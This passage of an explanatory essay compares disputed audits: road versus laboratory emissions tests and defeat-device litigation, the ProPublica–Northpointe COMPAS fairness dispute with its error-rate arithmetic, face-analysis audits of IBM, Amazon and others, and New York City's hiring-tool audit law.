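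The complaint about comparability is stronger. A limit applies to a particular test procedure, and regulators set this one for a cycle on flat rollers. Besch and colleagues partly addressed this by converting their road routes into roller cycles, so that they could run the same speeds in both places. But they left road gradient out of the simulation, and their highway route was hilly. Some of the Rams' excess on the highway may therefore come from climbing, which neither the roller tests nor the legal limit took into account.

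European data show why road emissions at a high multiple of the limit can't establish on their own that a car has a defeat device. Baldino and colleagues combined road results for 541 diesel cars from many makers. Cars certified to the older Euro 5 standard averaged 4.1 times their limit, and those certified to Euro 6 averaged 4.5 times. The limits are 0.180 grams per kilometre for Euro 5 and 0.080 for Euro 6, so the averages come to about 0.74 and 0.36 grams. The Volkswagen Passat in California, which had a proven defeat device, emitted between about 0.2 and 0.9 grams per kilometre. It polluted about as much as a typical European diesel, and it looked worse partly because the American limit was lower.

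In Fiat Chrysler's case the suspicion turned out to be right. The EPA accused the company in January 2017 of hiding software that altered the emission controls on about 104,000 vehicles. The company settled with the US government, California and owners in January 2019 for about $800 million, without admitting a deliberate scheme. In June 2022 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy and agreed to pay about $300 million. Prosecutors said that the subsidiary had calibrated the vehicles to emit less in the official tests than when customers drove them, and had misled regulators about it. The road tests had correctly indicated a problem, but the criminal case depended on what the company did to the software and what it told the authorities.

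### What the English court required

The comparability argument has been much more successful in England, where about 1.6 million people have sued carmakers over diesel emissions. Both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits outside the laboratory test, according to *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the High Court's official summary of its 10 July judgment. The owners therefore had to prove that the cars contained prohibited defeat devices.

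The judge, Sara Cockerill, defined prohibited devices narrowly. A device must sense some feature of the test and operate with the purpose of making the emission controls work better when it does. It was not enough for the owners to show that a setting made the controls less effective on the road. Out of 20 sample vehicles, she found prohibited devices in one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroëns, according to Leigh Day (2026), a law firm representing owners. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers, called the judgment a significant victory for the manufacturers in *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx emissions litigation* (2026).

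Under a broader legal definition of a defeat device, the judge would have found such devices in cars from every lead manufacturer, although most of the individual allegations would still have failed. She also found that road tests were difficult to interpret, and that no method for isolating one setting's effect on nitrogen oxides was entirely satisfactory. Renault and Nissan cars had some of the highest road emissions in the data that Baldino and colleagues collected, yet the court found no prohibited device in the ones it examined. Both findings can be correct, because high emissions can have causes other than a prohibited device.

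In October 2026 the High Court refused the owners permission to appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Their lawyers intend to ask the Court of Appeal for permission directly (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). The High Court had also scheduled a further trial on remedies for that October. Mercedes argues that buyers of cars with defeat devices suffered no loss (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*). The carmakers also want more than £120 million towards their legal costs, and the owners have warned that their insurance might not cover it (Law360, *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*).

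The sample vehicles dated from 2012 to 2017. European law now makes a drive on public roads part of certification for newer models, which has largely removed the argument about test conditions.

### Europe's test on the road

Since September 2017, a new model in the EU has had to pass a real-driving emissions test as well as the laboratory one. A driver takes the car through town, along country roads and onto a motorway while a portable instrument measures its emissions. Regulators divide the road result by the laboratory limit to get the conformity factor, which must stay below a set maximum.

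The first maximum was 2.1 times the laboratory limit, so a diesel with a limit of 0.080 grams could emit up to 0.168 grams on the road. The allowance covered the portable instrument's margin of error and gave makers time to improve their cars. The EU later lowered the maximum to 1.43 and then, for models approved from September 2023, to 1.1.

The choice of threshold changes the result for a large share of cars. Of the Euro 6 diesels in *Road tested*, 10% stayed within the laboratory limit on the road, but 26% would pass if the threshold were 2.1 times that limit. These figures are only rough guides to compliance, because the governments and organisations that ran the tests did not all use the official procedure.

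The road test also covers only some driving conditions, because its rules exclude data from driving considered too extreme. Baldino and colleagues argue that the excluded readings are likely to be the higher ones, since nitrogen oxide emissions rise steeply at engine loads outside the test's range. A maker could therefore tune a car to the limits of the road test, much as makers tuned earlier cars to the laboratory cycle, although unpredictable traffic would make this harder.

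### Fuel use and plug-in hybrids

Europe also measures fuel use directly in ordinary driving. Since 2021, new cars have had to carry a meter that records the fuel they use and the distance they travel. Carmakers collect the readings wirelessly or when a car comes in for service, and national authorities have also collected them at roadworthiness inspections since 2023.

The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) gave the first results, which covered about 617,000 cars, only 7% of those registered in 2021. The sample was lopsided, with Ford's German company and Mercedes-Benz supplying over 40% of the data. Petrol cars emitted 23.7% more carbon dioxide than their official figures and diesels 18.1% more, for a combined gap of 21.2%. Using readings from about 8 million cars, Díaz and colleagues put the combined gap at 18% for cars from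 2021 and 19% for cars from 2023.

They also compared the meters with the website where drivers log their own fuel, which gave a gap of only 11% to 12% for the same years. People who record every tank may drive more gently than other drivers, or own different cars. Whatever the reason, the ICCT's earlier figures from that site, including the 7.7% for 2018, are probably too low. The trend is more reliable, because both sources show the gap widening.

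The gap is much larger for plug-in hybrids because of an assumption in the official calculation. These cars can run on a battery or a fuel engine, so the official figure depends on a utility factor, the assumed share of distance driven on electricity. If a car emits 160 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery, a utility factor of 80% gives an official figure of 32 grams. If its owners drive only 20% of the distance on electricity, the car emits 128 grams, four times as much, even though the laboratory measurements are correct.

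The Commission found that plug-in hybrids from 2021 emitted 3.5 times their official figure. The latest official dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans from 2021 to 2024, according to the European Environment Agency. The campaign group Transport & Environment analysed it in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* and found that plug-in hybrids from 2024 averaged 145 grams on the road against 24 in the official test. A year earlier the figures were 138 and 28, so emissions on the road rose while the official figure fell.

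T&E campaigns for tighter rules, but its figures come from the official data, and the fivefold gap that Díaz and colleagues found for 2023 fits the trend. T&E's *Still smoking* blames heavier, more powerful models whose electric motors are too weak for them. The EU lowered the assumed share of electric driving in 2025 and plans to lower it again in 2027, but carmakers want it to cancel the second change. In models that makers upgraded after the first change, longer electric range offset three-quarters of the resulting rise in official emissions, but the longer range helps the climate only if owners plug their cars in.

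## Which errors count as bias: the COMPAS risk score

The dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, was about what to measure. Carmakers and their critics, by contrast, agreed that less nitrogen oxide was better and disagreed about where to measure a car's exhaust. In 2016 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica carried out an adversarial audit of COMPAS and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, reanalysed the same people, scores and arrests and concluded that it was not, though hardly any of the main figures in the two analyses conflicted.

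### What COMPAS scores

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. It gives a defendant separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of committing any new offence, committing a violent one and missing a court date. Northpointe calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The scores rank defendants against a local population, so a 7 for one of these risks does not mean a 70% chance of that outcome.

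The inputs include age, past offences and some answers from a 137-item questionnaire. One item is about how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage (Rudin, Wang and Coker 2018, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*). The company, which has traded as equivant since 2017, says that most of the items concern a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score (equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*). It keeps the exact formula secret.

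Hamilton (2019), in *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, writes that the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, has used COMPAS since 2008 to inform judges' pretrial release decisions. Elsewhere, parole boards use such scores, and judges sometimes use them in sentencing. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected a challenge to COMPAS because the score was only advisory, but it required a written warning to judges that the maker does not disclose how it weighs the factors. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, object that a judge who can't see how much a defendant's age or record contributed to the score has no good way to adjust it for anything else.

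### ProPublica's count

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records up to April 2016. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in just under 4%. They counted someone as a recidivist if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing.

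They also merged the medium and high scores into one "higher risk" group, because Northpointe's own guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores. A score of 5 or more therefore counted as a flag. The main comparison used 7,214 people, most of them Black or white:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
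| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were arrested again, then compared COMPAS's error rates by race within each group. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805, a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants the rate was 23%. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had not flagged, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. If judges had jailed everyone with a flag and released everyone else, then among defendants who would not have been arrested again, Black defendants would have been almost twice as likely as white defendants to go to jail.

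A longer criminal record does not explain all of the gap in false positive rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the gap was still considerable among defendants with few or no previous offences, and among those facing only minor charges.

### Northpointe's count

Northpointe replied in July 2016 with a 37-page self-audit on ProPublica's data, and in its announcement the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias (equivant's *Response to ProPublica*). The audit started with the flagged defendants and measured how many had a new arrest. The totals were 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants (63%) and 505 of 854 white defendants (59%). Northpointe considered these rates close enough for predictive parity, the condition that a flag is correct equally often in every group.

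It also argued that COMPAS was equally accurate for both races. One measure of this is how often, in a pair of defendants, the one who reoffends first had the higher score. Larson and colleagues had themselves found that COMPAS ranked about 62% of such pairs correctly for each race.

Hamilton points out that the company owned the product and that its choice of measure suited its interests, since a gap of 4 percentage points looks much better than one of 21. ProPublica was also trying to persuade the public, and titled its article "Machine Bias".

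Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, researchers outside the company, also sided with it in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They compared rearrest rates within each risk category. Police had rearrested 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with low scores, 53% and 56% of those with medium scores, and 73% and 75% of those with high scores. A score therefore meant roughly the same thing for both races, which is the usual test for bias in educational and psychological testing. The researchers said they were not endorsing COMPAS.

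They also objected that Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. But Broward was using the scales before trial, so an audit of the county's practice had to examine that use. The objection is a stronger argument against generalizing from Broward to COMPAS elsewhere.

### ProPublica's rejoinder

Northpointe complained that merging medium and high scores had inflated the false positive rates. ProPublica answered that among defendants with no new arrest, 16% of Black defendants and 5% of white defendants had high scores. Counting only high scores as flags raised the ratio of the Black false positive rate to the white rate from about two to about three.

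Northpointe was right that a lower threshold produces more false positives, but raising it did not remove the disparity. Whether the disparity got worse depends on the arithmetic, because the ratio rose while the difference fell from 21 percentage points to 11. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of thresholds. (Auditors of face-analysis software also argue about thresholds.)

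ProPublica's broader answer was that Northpointe had taken the judge's point of view. A judge who sees a flag wants to know how often flags are right, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely they are to be flagged anyway. ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that the same system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

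The rejoinder itself confused these two questions when it reported that 45% of "higher risk" Black defendants had been misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones. Those percentages are the shares of defendants with no new arrest who had been flagged as higher risk. Among defendants who were flagged, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so this error rate was higher for white defendants.

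The technical reply contains a similar mistake. ProPublica had calculated that a flag was 2.23 times as common among white defendants with a new arrest as among white defendants without one. For Black defendants, the ratio was 1.61. ProPublica concluded that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black defendant, but its own table puts the rates at 59% for flagged white defendants and 63% for flagged Black defendants. The ratios measure how much a flag raises the odds of a new arrest, and Black defendants started from higher odds.

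### Why the measures conflict

A derivation shows why both sides could be right about their figures. Among N defendants, let p be the base rate, the share whom police will arrest again. Let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flags that are correct.

The tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying these two expressions gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

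FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova used this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, police will arrest 500 people again, and the tool flags 325 of them. Because 40% of its flags are wrong, it also flags about 217 of the other 500, for an FPR of about 0.43. In a group with a base rate of 0.4, it correctly flags 260 people and wrongly flags about 173 of the other 600, for an FPR of about 0.29. People who are not arrested again are therefore about 1.5 times as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group, even though flags are equally reliable in both groups and the tool catches the same share of future arrests.

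A designer could equalise the error rates instead. With an FPR of 0.30 and an FNR of 0.35 in both groups, a flag would be correct 68% of the time in the first group and 59% in the second. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group.

An imperfect tool therefore can't equalise all three measures when base rates differ between groups. The one practical exception would be a tool that never wrongly flagged anyone, since its false positive rate would be zero in every group, but COMPAS wrongly flags many people.

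In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and the false positive rates were 45% and 23%. The identity links the two false positive rates. Substituting the Black base rate into the calculation for white defendants raises their false positive rate from 23% to 38%. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who went on to a new arrest, 72% compared with 52% for white defendants, and substituting that figure raises the rate to 53%. Its flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which brings the rate down to the observed 45%. This calculation doesn't identify causes, because in practice a change to one of these quantities usually shifts the others.

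Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping flags equally reliable (predictive parity) would require the false negative rate for Black defendants to rise from 28% to about 70%. She thought it might sometimes be better to give up predictive parity, for instance by using a different threshold for each group. Two people with the same score could then get different labels because of their race.

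Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that doesn't involve a threshold. They treat the score as a probability and require calibration, which means, for example, that 60% of the people in each group with a score of 0.6 have the outcome. They also require the two groups to have the same average score among people with the outcome, and the same average score among people without it.

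Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people with the outcome. If x is the average score of those people and y the average score of everyone else, then p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which rearranges to:

y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

If x is 0.6, y must be 0.4 in a group with a base rate of 0.5 and about 0.27 in a group with a base rate of 0.4. The two groups can share the same x and y only if their base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with x = 1 and y = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem also applies to a judge's own estimates.

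### A mistake in the data

The identity explains how two correct analyses could disagree, but ProPublica's data also contained an error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the dates when defendants were scored. The arrest records ended around 1 April 2016, so ProPublica could follow people for two years only if they were scored by 1 April 2014. It correctly dropped people scored later who had no new arrest, but kept 998 who did have one. This raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

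| | Black, ProPublica's data | Black, corrected | White, ProPublica's data | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Flags that were correct | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates did not change because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and ProPublica had selected those people correctly. The false negative rates barely changed because the 998 extra people had about the same mix of scores as the other recidivists. ProPublica's mistake therefore affected Northpointe's figures more than its own main finding, which still held. After the correction, about half the flags on white defendants were wrong, and the racial gap in how often flags were correct grew from 4 percentage points to 6.

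Although ProPublica had published the data and code, three years passed before Barenstein described the problem. Northpointe and Flores et al. had both reanalysed the data without noticing it.

### How age enters the score

ProPublica also ran a regression of the kind used in the pay disputes and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score after controlling for age, sex, previous crimes and later reoffending. If that is right, a difference in base rates can't be the whole explanation.

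Rudin and colleagues argued that the regression was faulty because it handled age badly. Northpointe's practitioner guide gave a formula in which each year of age lowers the score by a fixed amount. But in the Broward data, a year seemed to lower the general score more than two and a half times as much for people under 33 as for people over 50. Black defendants in Broward were younger on average, so if a regression understates the effect of youth, some of that effect can appear as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the score and tried to predict the rest. With their most accurate method, adding race reduced the prediction error by only about 3%.

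Rudin and colleagues' criticism does not quite fit the model that ProPublica published. They describe the model as using a linear term for age, but its table has three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Bands can capture some of the curve, but they treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. Some of the effect the regression showed for race may therefore still have been an effect of age, though perhaps less of it than Rudin and colleagues supposed.

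Rudin and colleagues' own reconstruction is also uncertain, because they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use that go into the general score. Northpointe responded to their findings by saying that the formula in the guide was an informal description for practitioners, but they pointed out that it was an equation.

The disagreement continued in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), which applied methods for separating causes from correlations to ProPublica's data and concluded that race does cause higher COMPAS scores. Such methods need assumptions about whatever the data leave out, which here includes much of the questionnaire. Whether race causes higher scores is a factual question, unlike the choice between error rates, and Northpointe could do the most to settle it by releasing the formula and the inputs.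 By 2020 the company was trying to make its model public under a patent, according to Rudin and colleagues.

They also showed that a model using only age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, so unequal false positive rates can't establish that a formula uses race. But someone a court wrongly jails has the same complaint whether the score depended on race or on something that differs between races.

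### What the proof leaves open

Northpointe called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence" of applying unbiased rules to groups with different scores. The identity only partly supports this defense. Some imbalance is unavoidable if flags are equally reliable for both groups, but its size also depends on how good the tool is. If the PPV in the worked example were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the false positive rates would be about 16% and 11%, a gap of 5 points instead of 14.

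The theorem also doesn't show which error is worse. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future offender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. An official who accepted the lowest figure would flag anyone whose chance of a new arrest was above 1/(1 + 2.6), or about 28%, whereas the threshold would be 50% if the official thought the errors equally bad.

ProPublica's data error barely changed the error rates, but it could have changed whom the official with the 28% bar decided to hold. In the original data, police had rearrested 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants with low scores, so the official would see a case for flagging even low scorers. In the corrected data, the figures are 27% and 22%, so the official would flag neither group.

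Both sides also treated a new arrest as a new offence. Chouldechova notes that in 2015 American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people counted as false positives had probably reoffended without getting caught. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the recorded base rates will differ even if both groups reoffend at the same rate.

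Suppose that 60% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police catch five in six reoffenders in the first group but only two in three in the second. The recorded base rates will be 50% and 40%, as in the earlier example, and a tool with the same PPV and FNR as before will appear to satisfy predictive parity. But if police catch flagged and unflagged reoffenders equally often within each group, 72% of the flagged people in the first group actually reoffend, compared with 90% in the second. The actual false positive rates are about 38% and 11%, further apart than the recorded 43% and 29%.

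Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that bias in arrest records undermines the usual claim that making COMPAS fairer would make it less accurate, because that claim relies on those records to measure accuracy. They say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. Their objection applies to both ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's predictive parity, because both count arrests. The size of any distortion in Broward is hard to estimate because, as they acknowledge, there are reliable figures on whom the police arrest but not on who commits crimes.

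## Which product, setting and cases are examined: face analysis and hiring software

ProPublica and Northpointe analysed the same defendants, scores and arrests. Auditors of commercial AI products often can't do that, because the maker keeps updating the software and each side picks its own settings and test cases. In February 2018 IBM reported that its face-analysis software got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong 3.46% of the time. Outside researchers tested IBM's updated software that August and found an error rate of 16.97% for darker-skinned women.

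### Five companies and one set of photographs

Face-analysis software can guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Developers had been testing such programs on photo collections in which as few as 22.5% of the faces were women's and as few as 5.4% had darker skin. In a collection with both proportions, darker-skinned women might make up only about 1% of the faces. A program could misclassify a third of these women's faces and lose less than half a percentage point of overall accuracy.

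Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru assembled a more balanced collection for their 2017 audit, Gender Shades. Their Pilot Parliaments Benchmark has more than 1,200 photographs of members of parliament, 44.6% of them women and 46.4% with darker skin. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*, Buolamwini worked with a dermatologic surgeon to classify each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a set of six skin types originally used to assess the risk of sunburn. They counted types IV to VI as darker.

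Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, and named all three when they published in February 2018. By the end of June each company had released a new version. On 21 August, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos, a smaller face-recognition company. The error rates were:

| | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
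|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0% | 8.7% |

Amazon's product misclassified almost a third of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. An auditor who looked only at the last column would have missed this and thought the product somewhat worse than the others.

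Raji and Buolamwini credit the public naming for the improvements. This is plausible, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. But there are no 2017 figures for Kairos and Amazon, so nobody can tell whether they were improving just as fast without the publicity. The companies could also have tuned their software to this one test, as carmakers did with the driving cycle. The researchers had not shared the photographs, but their paper contained enough information to rebuild the collection.

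### IBM's figure and the outside figure

IBM measured its 3.46% error rate on its own approximate replica of the Gender Shades test, so the two figures come from different photographs. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The benchmark probably has about 250 darker-skinned women, so the outside figure has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, and IBM's figure is more than five standard errors away. IBM's photographs may still have been easier to classify, for instance because of better lighting.

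The two sides also used different thresholds. The software gives each guess a confidence score, and Raji and Buolamwini accepted whichever sex had the higher score, however low it was. IBM counted only the guesses above 99% confidence. Leaving out the doubtful cases lowers the error rate, and a rough calculation shows how many IBM would have had to leave out if this were the whole explanation. Suppose the software was wrong 3.46% of the time above the threshold and did no better than a coin toss below it. To average 17%, it would need to have about 29% of darker-skinned women below the threshold:

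0.71 × 3.46% + 0.29 × 50% ≈ 17%

If its doubtful guesses were better than a coin toss, the share would have to be even larger. A customer whose program leaves doubtful faces unlabelled might therefore see IBM's error rate, but would get no answer for a large share of darker-skinned women. A customer who labels every face would see an error rate closer to the outside audit's. The outside audit also left out faces that the software failed to detect.

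The version is the hardest of the three to pin down. IBM released its new software in February 2018, about when it published its figure, and may have changed it again before the outside test in August. At least one critic, the Washington think tank ITIF (2019), confused the versions. It compared IBM's 3.46% with the "16.97 percent reported in the initial study", but the initial study had found 34.7%, and the 16.97% was for the updated product. ITIF also complained that the audit ignored confidence levels. That complaint was fair, and Gender Shades had acknowledged that confidence scores matter. Running the updated software on the parliamentary photographs with IBM's threshold would show how much of the gap the threshold explains.

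### Amazon's reply

Amazon's face software, Rekognition, has two features that are easy to confuse. Facial analysis describes a face, including its probable sex and whether it is smiling. Facial recognition, which police use to look for suspects, compares faces to find pictures of the same person. Raji and Buolamwini tested facial analysis. The day after their results came out in January 2019, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, called the paper misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He wrote that the two features use different technology and training data, so errors in one don't show how accurate the other is.

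Wood was right that a 31% error rate in guessing sex doesn't mean that 31% of police searches go wrong. He could also point to the paper's own wording, which promised to expose weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products". But Amazon sold facial analysis too, and the audit had found a large fault in it. Buolamwini answered that every system that analyses faces needs testing for harmful bias, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. About 45 AI researchers then signed an open letter that cited the audit and urged Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police, as reported in Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*. (Testers of chatbots face a similar choice, since they can examine a model with or without the filters that its product adds.)

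Wood also objected that the researchers had used an outdated version. They ran their test in August 2018, and Amazon made what he called significant improvements in November. AWS had tested the latest version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. A sample of that size would normally be enough to detect a gap of a few percentage points, let alone one of 31.

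Both results could be correct if the November update fixed the problem. Running the August version on the same 12,000 images would have separated the effect of the update from the effect of the photographs, but Wood reported no such test. He also criticised the researchers for not sharing their confidence threshold, though he did not give the one AWS had used in its own test of gender labels. The 99% threshold he recommended was for police matching faces, which is a different task.

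### Congress and the 80% default

That recommendation came from an earlier argument. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested the matching feature, so Amazon could not object that the ACLU had picked the wrong one. The ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photos into Rekognition and searched them for every member of Congress, at a cost of $12.33 (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). The software wrongly matched 28 members with people in the arrest photos.

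Eleven of the 28 falsely matched members were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. If the false matches had fallen on members at random, a share at least that high would occur about once in 70 tries. That is fairly good evidence of a disparity in this search, but the mix of arrest photos may have caused some of it, because a Black politician has more chances of resembling someone in a database with many Black faces.

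Rekognition scores the similarity of two faces from 0 to 100, and the customer sets the minimum score that counts as a match. The ACLU had kept the default, which is 80% according to AWS's technical documentation page *SearchFacesByImage*. Amazon replied that this was the wrong setting for police work. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company said it guided police to use at least 95%. A company blog post of 27 July recommended 99%, according to the excerpt in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018).

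Raising the threshold to reduce false matches also makes the software miss more true ones. Wood later reported that AWS had compared photos from parliamentary websites with a million other images and found no false matches at a 99% threshold. He did not report how many true matches the software missed at that setting. Without that number the result is hard to judge, because a program that never declared a match would also make no false ones. A presentation by the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, showed a correct identification with a score of 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have rejected.

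Gizmodo found that Washington County, the only police client Amazon had acknowledged, used no threshold. According to the Daily Herald, deputies received five possible matches for every search, however low the scores, and did not see the scores. If the ACLU had done the same, Rekognition would have returned five faces for each member of Congress, almost certainly all wrong. The sheriff's office said that it treated the results as leads and that investigators could not act on a lead alone. Neither the ACLU's 80% threshold nor Amazon's 99% reproduced the office's practice. Because an officer chose among the five faces, an audit of police use would have to test the officers as well as the software.

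The default still matters because customers get it unless they change it. The ACLU's test is a reasonable estimate of what happens when a customer accepts a match at that setting without checking further. Amazon's objection would have been stronger if it had required police clients to use a 99% threshold, but a spokesperson told Gizmodo that using a lower threshold was not irresponsible.

### What later tests found

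In 2019 NIST measured demographic differences in 189 face-recognition algorithms. They falsely matched photos of different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. African-American women often had the highest rates. Large gaps therefore existed in matching faces as well as in guessing sex, which supports Buolamwini's wider concern. The study is only indirect evidence about Rekognition, which Wood had said nobody could download for testing outside Amazon's systems.

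A later test by iBeta, a NIST-accredited laboratory, did cover Rekognition. AWS reports the results in *Rekognition face matching*, which describes the version current in October 2024. iBeta divided people into six groups by skin tone and sex and set the threshold at 95. In every group, the software correctly rejected at least 99.99988% of pairs showing different people and recognised at least 99.97% of pairs showing the same person. The images were sharp, well lit and unobstructed, so the figures don't apply to a blurry frame from a shop camera.

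iBeta's results also look less perfect in a large search. The ACLU compared 535 politicians with 25,000 photos, which makes about 13.4 million pairs. At iBeta's worst rate for any group, 1.2 false matches per million pairs, that search would produce about 16 false matches. This is an upper figure because the other groups did at least as well, and it is rough because the photographs were different. The ACLU's 28 false matches came to about two per million pairs, or one politician in 19, and both Amazon and the ACLU could accurately have used either figure.

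The argument about police settings mattered less in practice by the time of that evaluation. Amazon paused police use of its face-recognition product in June 2020, and the 2024 description still lists a moratorium on using face matching in criminal investigations. IBM left the face-recognition business.

### What New York's hiring audit measures

The researchers and the ACLU could test these products because anyone could buy access to them. A job applicant can't do the same with the software that a particular employer uses to rank applications. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor examine the tools every year and to post a summary of the results. Employers must also tell candidates about the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk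 for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool advances 120 of 400 men (30%) and 63 of 300 women (21%). The impact ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.70. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign under a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases.

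The ratio compares outcomes without accounting for whether the rejected women were qualified. It is one of several possible measures, as in the COMPAS dispute. The ratio is also unstable in small groups. If a tool advances three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, and advancing one more woman would bring it to 1.

The choice of cases can matter as much as the formula. The city requires historical data from actual use of the tool, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that in some circumstances the data may come from other employers. For example, a tool might advance 30% of 10,000 men and 30% of 10,000 women at a large employer, but 60 of 200 men and 30 of 200 women at a small firm. The small firm's impact ratio would be 0.50. If an auditor pooled the two employers, the ratio would be 0.99, and the small firm's applicants could not see the disparity in the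 published figure. The rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm and how to interpret the evidence.

### Who decides whether a tool counts

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that gives the software's score 45% of the weight and an interview 55% could reasonably conclude that it needs no audit, even if the score often decides who gets the job. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and outsiders rarely see how they weigh the score.

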